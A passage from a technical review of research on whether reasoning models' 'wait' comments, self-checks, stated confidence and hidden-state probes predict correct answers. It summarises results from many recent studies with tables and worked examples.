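R1-Zero probably had such a habit to build on. Its starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a *base model*, meaning one that has had only its initial training on text. When Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems, it already wrote "Aha!", "Let's check if we made an error" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected more often on the same problems, but more reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

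*From Emergence to Control* (2025) finds that a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also reflects on its work, though far less often than a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tests models at successive points in their initial training by giving them reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". The models could sometimes recognise the mistake and correct it. Because the experimenter supplies the "Wait,", the test doesn't show that the models would write it themselves.

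Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied how such habits affect later training. They gave a Qwen and a Llama model of the same size identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Qwen, which already verified its work and backtracked, improved far more than Llama, which rarely did either. Llama caught up when they first fine-tuned it on examples of these behaviours. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, if they showed the behaviours. The model evidently needed these behaviours in its repertoire for the reward to reinforce them.

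There is also evidence of this inside the network. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states of the base model Llama 3.1 8B that induces backtracking when they add it to a reasoning model derived from that base. Adding it to the base model doesn't have this effect. The direction therefore exists before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning has to connect it to backtracking.

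### Where the word comes from

Kou and colleagues separated the ability to backtrack from the use of the word "wait", which the evidence above does not do. They counted the word in 120 models, both before and after training where the starting model was available. They classed a model as writing "wait" if it used the word at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
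|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base model that lacks it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the top row gained a median of 42.9 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Answer-rewarded training can therefore produce large gains without the word. But these models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result doesn't settle what happened in the much larger R1-Zero. The exception, trained from Qwen3-4B, went from almost no uses of "wait" to 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections.

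In OLMo 3, whose developers released the intermediate versions, "wait" was nearly absent after the main phase of text training. It rose to about four uses per 1,000 tokens during a later phase whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. On one problem, the count rose from 10 to 36 in traces of roughly similar length, and some of the uses introduced trivial remarks such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

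Training on final answers made "wait" more frequent and also a somewhat better sign of an error. Kou and colleagues gave each version of OLMo 3 pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with an added arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it followed 47.1% of the partial solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so the ratio between them rose from about 2.4 to 2.9. The reward did not depend on whether "wait" marked an error, but one would expect this result if checks help mostly when there is an error to find. The test covers only added arithmetic errors, which are probably easier to notice than a mistaken approach.

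The amplification depends on the training recipe. When Kou and colleagues applied their own version of GRPO to the same OLMo 3 base for 400 steps, the rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting level. In the released model, the rate had risen to 1.58 times the base's by step 400.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait," to get it to use the word. The fine-tuned model wrote "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of training on final answers, it didn't write the word once in 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

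Kou and colleagues conclude that training penalised the word "Wait," itself. Length could have contributed to its disappearance, since nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward. But the word also vanished under a limit of 8,192 tokens, even from responses that finished, though about a fifth of the responses still hit the limit. Fine-tuning had attached "Wait," to the start of ordinary sentences, so there was little reason to expect it to lead to a useful check. A neutral "Next," planted in the same way fell to 12% of its initial rate. Training can therefore penalise useless words even without an explicit length penalty, perhaps because they slightly disrupt the working that follows.

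### Do changes of course help?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, counted changes of course instead of words. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, using GRPO. All three practised mathematics, and separate copies of the smallest practised cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. Every 50 steps, they sampled eight attempts per problem at each of four levels of randomness, which produced more than a million traces in all.

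A trace counted as having a *shift* only if it contained both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "actually", and a material revision of the plan. GPT-4o judged whether the plan had been materially revised, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. Shifts occurred in about 6.31% of traces and didn't become more helpful later in training. The smallest model was correct in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one.

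That gap is mostly a difference between tasks. About five in six of the smallest model's shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift. In mathematics, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. In crosswords, it was 20.1% with a shift and 9.6% without. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the difference in mathematics to about 8 points and left no clear effect in crosswords.

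Even the 8 points don't show that shifts do harm, because shifts may be more common in attempts that are already going badly. If "Wait" raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4, it helps a lot, but the success rate of attempts that contain it will still be below the average of 0.75. Finding out whether a shift helped would require comparing continuations from the same point with and without it.

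d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for true "Aha!" moments. For these, earlier versions of the model had to have failed the problem and rarely shifted on it, and the current version had to do better when it shifted than it did on average. Only 1.79% of samples qualified.

They then prompted the smallest model to answer again, adding an instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. The gain was larger where the first attempt had high *entropy*, meaning the model had spread its probability over many possible next tokens. In a somewhat larger set of pairs, accuracy rose by 15.38 points in the 20% with the highest entropy and by 5.82 points in the rest.

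Yet spontaneous shifts in mathematics were less common when entropy was high, which suggests that the model often failed to reconsider when doing so would have helped. The gain was measured against the first attempt, not against a second attempt without the instruction, so the extra try may account for part of it. With the instruction, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 5.97 points, but Llama lost 4.19.

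### Why this need not contradict R1-Zero

The two studies trained different models and counted different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the rise of "wait" in R1-Zero. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained for at most 1,000 steps, whereas "wait" was still rare in R1-Zero at step 4,000. Step counts aren't strictly comparable between runs, but their smallest model had also learned much less, improving from 31% to 35% on MATH-500. R1-Zero could write more than 30,000 tokens, but this model's mathematics answers were limited to 750, which leaves little room to abandon one approach and try another.

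The methods also measure different things. If a model writes "wait" 36 times and always returns to the same answer, a word count would be 36, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro would count no shift. Word counts can therefore rise a lot while the share of traces with a real change of plan stays the same.

The smallest model also had almost no habit of writing "wait" for training to amplify. Kou and colleagues included its released mathematics run among their 120 models and found that the word's rate rounded to zero at the beginning, middle and end of training. By the argument above, a short run that starts this way should leave the word rare.

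d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did test the finished DeepSeek-R1 too. Their tables show shifts in about 5% of its mathematics traces, although their main text gives a figure of at most 0.25%. Traces without a shift were correct 54% of the time, and those with one 20%. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports 97.3% on the same problems with up to 32,768 tokens, so the model was probably not reasoning in its usual way in their test. Their results are good evidence that small models do not quickly learn to rescue themselves, but weak evidence about a large model after long training.

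### Copying the words

Many widely used reasoning models learned to write "wait" by imitation. In *distillation*, developers fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on text that a stronger model, the teacher, has written. The training minimises

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where each aₜ is now the teacher's token. This resembles the policy gradient with a score of +1 for every attempt, except that the student didn't make the attempts. Whether the student would have succeeded has no effect on the training.

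This matters because the chance of success after the same text depends on the model. Suppose a teacher that has written "so the answer is 83" succeeds 84% of the time after "Wait" and 13% of the time otherwise. A weaker student might succeed 20% of the time after "Wait" and 13% otherwise. The teacher's "Wait" is a sign that it will probably recover. The student learns to write "Wait" just as often, but the word goes with a much smaller gain in its success rate. So the student's comments may have been shaped by what works for the teacher.

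A distilled model also learns its particular words for expressing doubt from its teacher. Most of the distilled models that Kou and colleagues examined write "wait" a few times per 1,000 tokens. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B hardly uses it but writes "but" 98 times and "perhaps" 28 times per 1,000 tokens. Someone who counted only "wait" would conclude that this model seldom expresses doubt.

Further training on final answers could in principle adapt the copied words to the student by reinforcing them according to the student's own success. But in OLMo 3's main reasoning model, which was first fine-tuned on traces, reinforcement learning changed little. The rate of "wait" rose from 3.9 to 4.5 per 1,000 tokens, and the model's tendency to flag planted errors stayed almost the same. Kou and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what "wait" indicates separately for each version of a model.

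## How well the written judgments predict a correct answer

Suppose the model in the 83-to-67 trace had written "Wait, let me double-check", counted the multiples again, got 83 and concluded "this checks out". The written judgment would have been favorable even though the answer was wrong. To compare such judgments with the truth, we can sort re-checks by whether the judgment is favorable and whether the answer is correct.

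| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model approves it | right stays right | wrong stays wrong |
| The model rejects it | right becomes wrong | wrong becomes right, or becomes a different wrong answer |

The in-text critic gives a *false approval* when a wrong answer stays wrong and a *false alarm* when the model rejects a right answer.

Researchers usually infer the judgment from what the model does next. If it proposes the same answer again, they count that as approval, even if it wrote "I'm not sure about this" first. The counts therefore reflect both the model's doubts and whether those doubts changed its answer.

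The share of answers a model approves is hard to interpret without knowing which answers were right. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a perfect critic approves only those 80, while a critic that approves all 100 gives no information about which are right. A more useful test is whether the model rejects wrong answers more often than right ones.

### Re-checks of a proposed answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a model first proposes an answer. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model, which did not have to solve the problems, listed every line in each chain that gave an answer or left only a trivial last step, such as taking a remainder. A program then compared each listed answer with the reference answer. Human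 reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 extracted answers they checked.

More than 90% of the re-checks left the answer unchanged, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that most chains contain only one distinct answer. Re-checks that corrected a wrong answer were mostly under 2% of the total. Averaged over the five problem sets, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 89.1% for its first answer to 90.6% for its final one, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 81.2% to 84.7%. The other six models gained between 1.5 and 3.5 percentage points. The text after the first answer made up between a sixth and nearly half of all tokens.

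Qwen3-8B's results on Olympiad Bench, a set of 675 olympiad-level problems, show how these figures fit into the table. Its first answer was right on 72.7% of the problems (about 491) and its final answer on 80.3% (about 542). Kang and colleagues don't report how many right answers became wrong on this set, so b stands for that number here.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
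| First answer right | 491 − b | b | 491 |
| First answer wrong | 51 + b | 133 − b | 184 |
| Total | 542 | 133 | 675 |

Whatever b is, at least 51 of the 184 attempts that began wrong (28%) ended right. This is compatible with the "under 2%" figure, which is a share of all re-checks. The model proposed about 6.1 answers per problem, which makes roughly 3,400 re-checks, and a net 51 corrections is 1.5% of those. The model finished with a wrong answer 133 times, so nearly one in five of its final approvals was false.

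Olympiad Bench is also a favourable case. On AIME 2024, the same model's accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%, a net gain of about 4 correct answers when 176 attempts had begun wrong. AIME answers are single integers, while Olympiad Bench accepts other forms, so some of the 51 Olympiad Bench answers that changed from wrong to right may have been incomplete answers that the model finished rather than mistakes it detected.

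In two smaller models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, a wrong answer was followed by a right one between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time. This rate didn't improve when they varied the share of training examples that contained a successful correction from none to all. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model's first answers by 7.7 points, but it raised the gain from later re-checks by only 0.1 points. Training on final answers evidently made this model better at solving problems but not much better at judging its own answers.

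The number of re-checks is also a poor sign that a model is likely to fail. Six of the eight models proposed more answers per problem on the easier MATH-500 than on AIME 2024. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 answers on MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024. If each re-check signalled a low chance of success, the easier problems should have had fewer re-checks.

### Checks inside the working

Many checks occur before the model has reached an answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided 1,260 chains into short steps and used language models to label how each step relates to earlier ones, such as by verifying or contradicting them. Chains from the reasoning models averaged 19.1 checks of a recent step and 6.1 checks of a finished answer.

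If a model miscounts the multiples of 3 but corrects the count before proposing an answer, Kang and colleagues' method records a correct first answer and no correction. Part of the accuracy of first answers may therefore come from self-checking.

Lee and colleagues looked at cases where the model explicitly corrected an earlier step. A language model acting as judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements as correct, so the corrections helped on average. But most of the steps the model overrode were already correct by the judge's standard. Some of these corrections may still have been justified, because a correct step can belong to an approach worth abandoning.

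They also compared the model's comments on individual steps with whether those steps were correct, which is the most direct test of the comments. On mathematics and science questions, 78.1% of steps were correct when the comment was positive ("Looks good"), 66.2% when it was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative. The judge saw only the step and the earlier steps it relied on, so the comment couldn't have influenced the verdict. The comments therefore help predict whether a step is correct, though almost half of the criticised steps were correct.

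A comment on a step is weaker evidence about the final answer than a comment on the answer itself. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the incorrect steps weren't used to derive the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. If a model writes "that can't be right" about a step and then drops it, the comment may be accurate but not very useful for predicting whether the attempt will succeed.

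Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, are less favourable to checks inside the working. They used GPT-5 to separate checks of an existing result from changes of approach, and found that 85% to 95% of the checks only confirmed the result. To test the labels, a person classified 1,000 reflective steps and found 518 changes of approach, 428 confirmations and 54 corrections. About 11% of those 482 checks therefore corrected something, which is several times the rate for re-checks of a proposed answer. The rate also depends on the sample, since GPT-5 labelled about 30% of checks as necessary in a separate collection of 10,000 from older competition problems.

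However, the labels don't separate true approvals from false ones. GPT-5's instructions put a check that missed a real error in the same category as one that rightly confirmed a correct result. Some of the 428 confirmations may therefore be false approvals, which matter most to someone relying on the model's written judgments.

Long and colleagues then tried stopping the checks. Whenever a detector found one, they inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. Chains became about 11% to 13% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points in three models, so the rare corrections had been helping accuracy.

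In another version, they looked up the 30 most similar checks in their collection and stopped a new check only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third, and chains became about 8% to 9% shorter. Changes this small could be noise. Still, the surrounding mathematics apparently helps predict whether a check will find anything, and the models don't make full use of that when they decide to check.

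### What a "wait" says about the outcome

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, recorded the probability that a model gave to various next words at each paragraph break in its chain. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average probability of "Wait" was 15.40% in chains that ended with a correct answer and 25.75% in chains that ended with a wrong one. "Therefore" was more probable in chains with correct answers (4.14%) than in those with wrong answers (1.60%).

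By Bayes' theorem, a "Wait" at a randomly chosen paragraph break multiplies the odds of success by 15.40/25.75, or about 0.6. A 0.75 chance of success would fall to about 0.64. The chance rose after "Wait" in the worked example, but this average covers every kind of "Wait", including those in attempts that never recover.

Problem difficulty may also explain some of the difference. Hard problems produce more wrong answers and may produce more "waits" too, in which case the word indicates little beyond that difficulty.

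A small experiment by Hwang and colleagues partly avoids this issue by comparing attempts at the same problem. They sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, discarded the fifth of the answers whose words looked least promising by this measure, and took a vote among the rest. This solved two more problems than an ordinary majority vote with one model, one more with another and no more with the third. The words may therefore indicate more than how hard the problem is, but three extra problems across three models is weak evidence.

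The role of a "wait" also depends on where it appears in the chain. Hwang and colleagues cut chains off at many points, prompted the model to answer immediately, and measured the probability of the correct answer. This only approximates the value, because the model has to stop working. In chains that reached the correct answer, the probability tended to rise in one sudden jump. Before the jump, the model typically used "wait" to reconsider its working, as in "Wait, but actually", while after the jump it typically used the word to re-examine something already settled, as in "Wait, but let me double-check".

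How strongly an early "wait" predicts a rise in the probability of the correct answer depends on the model's training. The distilled model learned from about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, which has the same base, learned from about 1,000. The distilled model's early "waits" were about four times as likely to precede a very large rise within the next 384 tokens, but s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many early "waits". It seems that s1.1-32B learned to write the word more thoroughly than it learned when to use it.

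Someone reading a chain can't sort the "waits" this way, because finding the jump requires knowing the correct answer. The phrasing gives a partial clue, though. "Let me double-check" comes after the answer has settled more often than "but actually" does, so it should be less worrying.

The probability that the model gives to "Wait" is also informative, though it doesn't appear in the text. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared reflections that only affirm earlier work with all others. The model tended to give a lower probability to the first word of the affirming ones. When "Wait" had a low probability, the alternatives often included continuing with the solution.

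They then blocked "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold, which shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% with nearly the same accuracy. The threshold is a rough filter, because the two kinds of reflection overlap and the automatic labels agreed with human ones only 80.6% of the time. A reader sees the same word whether the model gave it a probability of 0.2 or 0.9, and so misses some of the information about whether the check is likely to change anything.

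### Asking for a rating

Unlike spontaneous comments, elicited confidence can be requested for every answer and has a fixed scale. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to answer questions and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The exact count may be unreliable because the published tables give two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, identical figures on every set, which looks like a copying error.

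In some models, calibration improved more than ranking. On the TriviaQA question set, the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its ordinary counterpart. Its AUC was 0.782, compared with 0.769. The reasoning model's ratings were less inflated, but only slightly better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Across other subjects, its AUC ranged from 0.842 on one set of mathematics questions to 0.537, barely above guessing, on a set of difficult questions outside mathematics. It seldom gave a rating below 55%.

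Yoon and colleagues also tested how the chain of thought affects the rating. They stopped chains after each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a rating. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the chain went on, but the ordinary models' did not.

Next, GPT-4.1 rewrote the distilled model's chains in two ways, and the distilled model rated its answers again. The figures are for TriviaQA.

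| Chain of thought | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives, revisions and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |

Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its ratings separated right from wrong answers better. It rated almost every answer either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were usually right. Removing the alternatives and revisions worsened both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers. The hedges seem mainly to have lowered the model's stated confidence, while its attempts to find another answer helped it identify doubtful ones. Making the model think for longer by adding "Wait," did not reliably improve calibration.

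Small models often give nearly the same rating to everything. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher. The AUC for predicting a correct answer from the rating ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, where 0.5 is chance.

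Cacioli sorted the results into a table like the one at the start of this section, counting any rating of at least 50 as an approval. Each of the seven models approved about 95% or more of its wrong answers, and two approved all of them. One was a distilled reasoning model, so training on long chains of thought doesn't guarantee a useful rating. The test used one very short prompt and only trivia questions. A fuller prompt or a larger model might produce more varied ratings.

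Training can make a model's written confidence more informative. In a second study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B initially gave near-maximum ratings 97.7% of the time. Its ratings predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the spread of its next-token probabilities. Cacioli then sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were correct. This target is close to a sampled estimate of the model's chance of answering the question correctly.

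After training, the AUC of the stated rating was 0.774 on new questions. The model almost always gave a rating of 95% or 5%, and its answers were right 77.1% of the time when it wrote 95% and 22.3% of the time when it wrote 5%. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. The result needs replication because the successful version was a change made after the planned experiment had failed, and because the model's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Still, it agrees with the work of Shan and colleagues, who trained a critic to write accurate ratings.

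Even a rating that predicts success may add little to what other measurements already predict. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) compares ratings from larger commercial models with a separate score computed from the geometry of their reasoning. On medical questions, Gemini's rating alone had an AUC of 0.751, but adding it to the geometry score raised the AUC by only 0.002. Claude's rating added 0.112 on a general set of difficult questions and 0.006 on graduate-level science questions. A rating's usefulness therefore depends on the model, the subject and what else the reader can measure.

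### Asking for a verdict

A true-or-false verdict is the simplest judgment to fit into the two-by-two table. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had each model answer a multiple-choice question, then asked it whether its answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to "True" as the score.

For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this score had an AUC of 0.886, compared with 0.753 for the probability the model gave to the text of its answer, which requires no second question. The model was wrong on 39.8% of all the questions, but on only 12.1% of the half with the most favourable verdicts.

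On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same model's verdict had an AUC of 0.667, below the 0.742 for the probability of the answer. One possible explanation is that the misconception that produces a wrong answer may also make it look right on review, though Phalod cautions that the two sets of questions differ in other ways. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.363, which means it tended to approve its wrong answers more strongly than its right ones.

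A distilled reasoning model with 8 billion parameters judged its answers no better than chance on either set. But it answered only 27.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, which is close to guessing among four options, and it could not write a chain of thought during the test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well it would judge an answer it had reached by reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, the verdicts were informative only for the three models that could answer around half the questions or more, and the other two models were close to guessing.

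### How much each kind of judgment tells a reader

Odds ratios allow a rough comparison of these results. If 80% of approved answers and 50% of rejected answers are correct, the odds of being correct are 4 to 1 for approved answers and 1 to 1 for rejected ones, so the odds ratio is 4. The table gives this ratio for the judgments for which the studies report suitable figures.

| Comparison | What is right or wrong | Ratio of the odds |
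|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative comment on a step, from Lee and colleagues | the step | 4.3 |
| No "Wait" or "Wait" at a paragraph break, from Hwang and colleagues | the final answer | 1.9 |
| Rating of 95% or 5% after special training, from Cacioli | the answer | 11.7 |

The highest figure comes from a model trained specifically to give such ratings. Among spontaneous judgments, explicit criticism of a particular step is considerably more informative than "Wait" alone, although it is direct evidence only about that step, not about the final answer. Approval of a finished answer is harder to compare with these because the models approve almost every answer.

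The evidence therefore only partly supports the first condition. The words predict success, but most of these comparisons mix easy and hard problems, so they don't show how much the words improve a prediction based on difficulty alone. For a reader who has only the chain of thought, the most useful warning is probably a negative comment on a step that the final answer still depends on.

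## Estimates of success found in hidden states

To judge whether "wait" reports an internal estimate, we need to know which estimates a model's hidden states contain. Researchers have looked for several different quantities and tend to call all of them confidence or value. What a probe measures depends on its target. In the 83-to-67 trace, a high probe score just after "Wait" would be wrong as an estimate of whether the current answer, still 83, is correct, but right as an estimate of the likely outcome. Felt confidence, meaning how sure the model would say it is, may differ from both.

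### Whether the current answer is right

Zhang and colleagues cut chains of thought into chunks at words such as "wait" and trained their probe to predict whether the answer in each chunk was correct. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer in each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. The full probe has two layers, which multiply the hidden state by a learned matrix, set negative results to zero, and combine the rest into a probability. In many cases a single layer was enough, which suggests that correctness varies roughly along one direction in the hidden states.

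Across six reasoning models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, the AUC was mostly above 0.7, and it was above 0.9 for a distilled 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. Calibration errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

The probes transferred well within mathematics. For a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a probe trained on MATH ranked GSM8K answers as well as one trained on GSM8K (AUC 0.83 against 0.82). Transfer between subjects was worse. A probe trained on logic puzzles had an AUC of 0.74 on MATH, compared with 0.84 for the MATH probe, and its calibration error was 0.19 instead of 0.03. A probe score of 0.8 can therefore correspond to different rates of correct answers in different subjects.

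Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the coming answer's correctness from earlier paragraphs in the chunk. Its predictions were right 65% of the time a tenth of the way through, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so calling every answer right would score about 77%. The AUC of 0.84 is better evidence, because a high share of right answers doesn't inflate it.

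Next, they used the probe to stop the same model early, at the first answer whose score passed a threshold.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy on MATH | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops by itself | 88.6% | none |
| Probe score above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probe score above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

A simpler rule, stopping after a fixed number of answers, reached about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same length. The probe was therefore identifying answers at which it was safe to stop.

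Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to use it efficiently. However, the model they tested learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it may have copied when to stop from that model. The wasted tokens show that it doesn't use this information about correctness well for stopping, but it might still use it to correct mistakes.

### Choosing among finished solutions

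A probe can score well by detecting that a problem is hard. One remedy is to compare only solutions to the same problem, as Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, did. They trained a small network of about 2 million parameters to read a model's hidden states at the end of each reasoning step and give the whole solution a score s. Its target is a ranking. For each pair of a correct solution i and an incorrect solution j, the loss is

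log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The loss is 0.69 if the two solutions score equally and 0.13 if the correct one scores 2 higher. Both solutions answer the same question, so scoring them by the question's difficulty can't reduce the loss.

On GSM8K, with solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best version had an AUC of 0.724 when comparing solutions to the same problem. A network of similar size that was given only the text had an AUC of 0.519, barely above chance. The hidden states therefore contain information about correctness beyond the difficulty of the problem.

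The text may still contain the same information, since the text-only network had to learn language from scratch, while the hidden states come from a language model that is already trained. A text verifier with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the hidden-state network on GSM8K and better on harder problems. Using hidden states mainly saves compute, because the model has already produced them. When choosing the best of eight solutions, the small hidden-state network matched or beat a text verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 settings.

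Most of these experiments used Qwen3 with its long reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, Li and Zhu compared a network that read the entire output with one that read only the final answer section, after the chain of thought. On MATH-500, reading only the answer section gave a higher AUC within problems, at 0.884 versus 0.672 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.736 versus 0.669 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

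Their explanation is that hidden states during the chain reflect temporary mistakes that the model later corrects. In the 83-to-67 trace, the hidden state at "83" may well reflect a wrong answer, which is misleading about a solution that ends at 67. A hidden-state verifier can therefore judge finished work well without giving a good running estimate of value.

### Finding where a solution failed

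It is harder still to locate the step that ruined a solution. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied failed chains from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They ran continuations from many points in each chain and sorted the failures into three kinds:

- In a *capability gap*, the model had almost no chance of success from the start.
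- In a *near miss*, it could still have succeeded from every point they tested, including the last.
- In the remaining chains, one step ended the chance of recovery. Their term is a PIT step, but *fatal step* is easier to remember.

Let V*ₜ be the highest sampled value at step t or any later step of the same chain. The fatal step is the first one with V*ₜ ≤ 0.1. The definition includes later values because the model might recover after the sampled value hits zero. If the values after six steps are 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0.3, 0.05 and 0, the fatal step is the fifth, since the value rose back to 0.3 after the third.

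Subhnil and colleagues first trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was correct. It was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.81 for both models. But a classifier using eleven simple text features, such as how often the model verified or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. They had decided in advance to count only a gap of at least 0.05 as evidence that a probe was using information from the hidden states, and both gaps were smaller.

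The probe also missed many failures. The table gives the share of wrong answers to which it assigned a probability of at least 0.5.

| Kind of failure | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Fatal step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

When most answers are right, a probe can be calibrated and still miss every failure. If it gives 0.8 to 1,000 chains and 800 of them succeed, it is perfectly calibrated but misses all 200 failures. More worryingly, the actual probe gave its highest estimates to the failures that were least likely to recover. One possible explanation is that the model had already settled on a wrong answer, and its hidden states resembled those it has after settling on a right one.

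Another probe, trained on success rates from points in failed chains, reversed this order. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the original probe scored a randomly chosen chain with a fatal step above a randomly chosen near miss with probability 0.76, while the new probe did so with probability 0.40. The two probes also differ in design, so the difference in training targets may not explain the whole reversal. Since both probes read the same hidden states but ranked the failures in opposite orders, it would be a mistake to treat either ranking as the model's own opinion.

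To locate fatal steps, Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on the steps themselves and compared them with a rule that uses only the length of the chain. The rule always guesses a fixed fraction of that length, because fatal steps tend to come about 70% to 75% of the way through. In the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the fatal one 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the probe, which did worse than the rule in all ten runs. In the larger model, a probe trained on sampled values scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

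An average of five probes slightly beat the rule in one version of the experiment, so the hidden states may contain some information about where a chain went wrong. The labels are also noisy, since they come from only 4 to 16 continuations per point. For now, running continuations is a better way to locate the error than using these probes.

### Expected reward in a few coordinates

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, come closer to the classical critic, because the target of their probe is the expected final reward. They trained it with *temporal-difference learning*, which compares each estimate with the one that follows. For a partial solution sₜ, the error is

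δₜ = γV̂(sₜ) − V̂(sₜ₋₁),

where V̂ is the probe's estimate and γ is a constant very close to 1. At the end, the error is r − V̂(s_T), the difference between the actual reward and the last estimate. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors.

In the 83-to-67 trace, this pulls the estimate at "83" towards the estimates after each possible next word. Those average 0.40, which is the correct value at "83". Xu and colleagues prefer this to predicting the final reward directly, because a direct prediction can rely on fixed features of the question.

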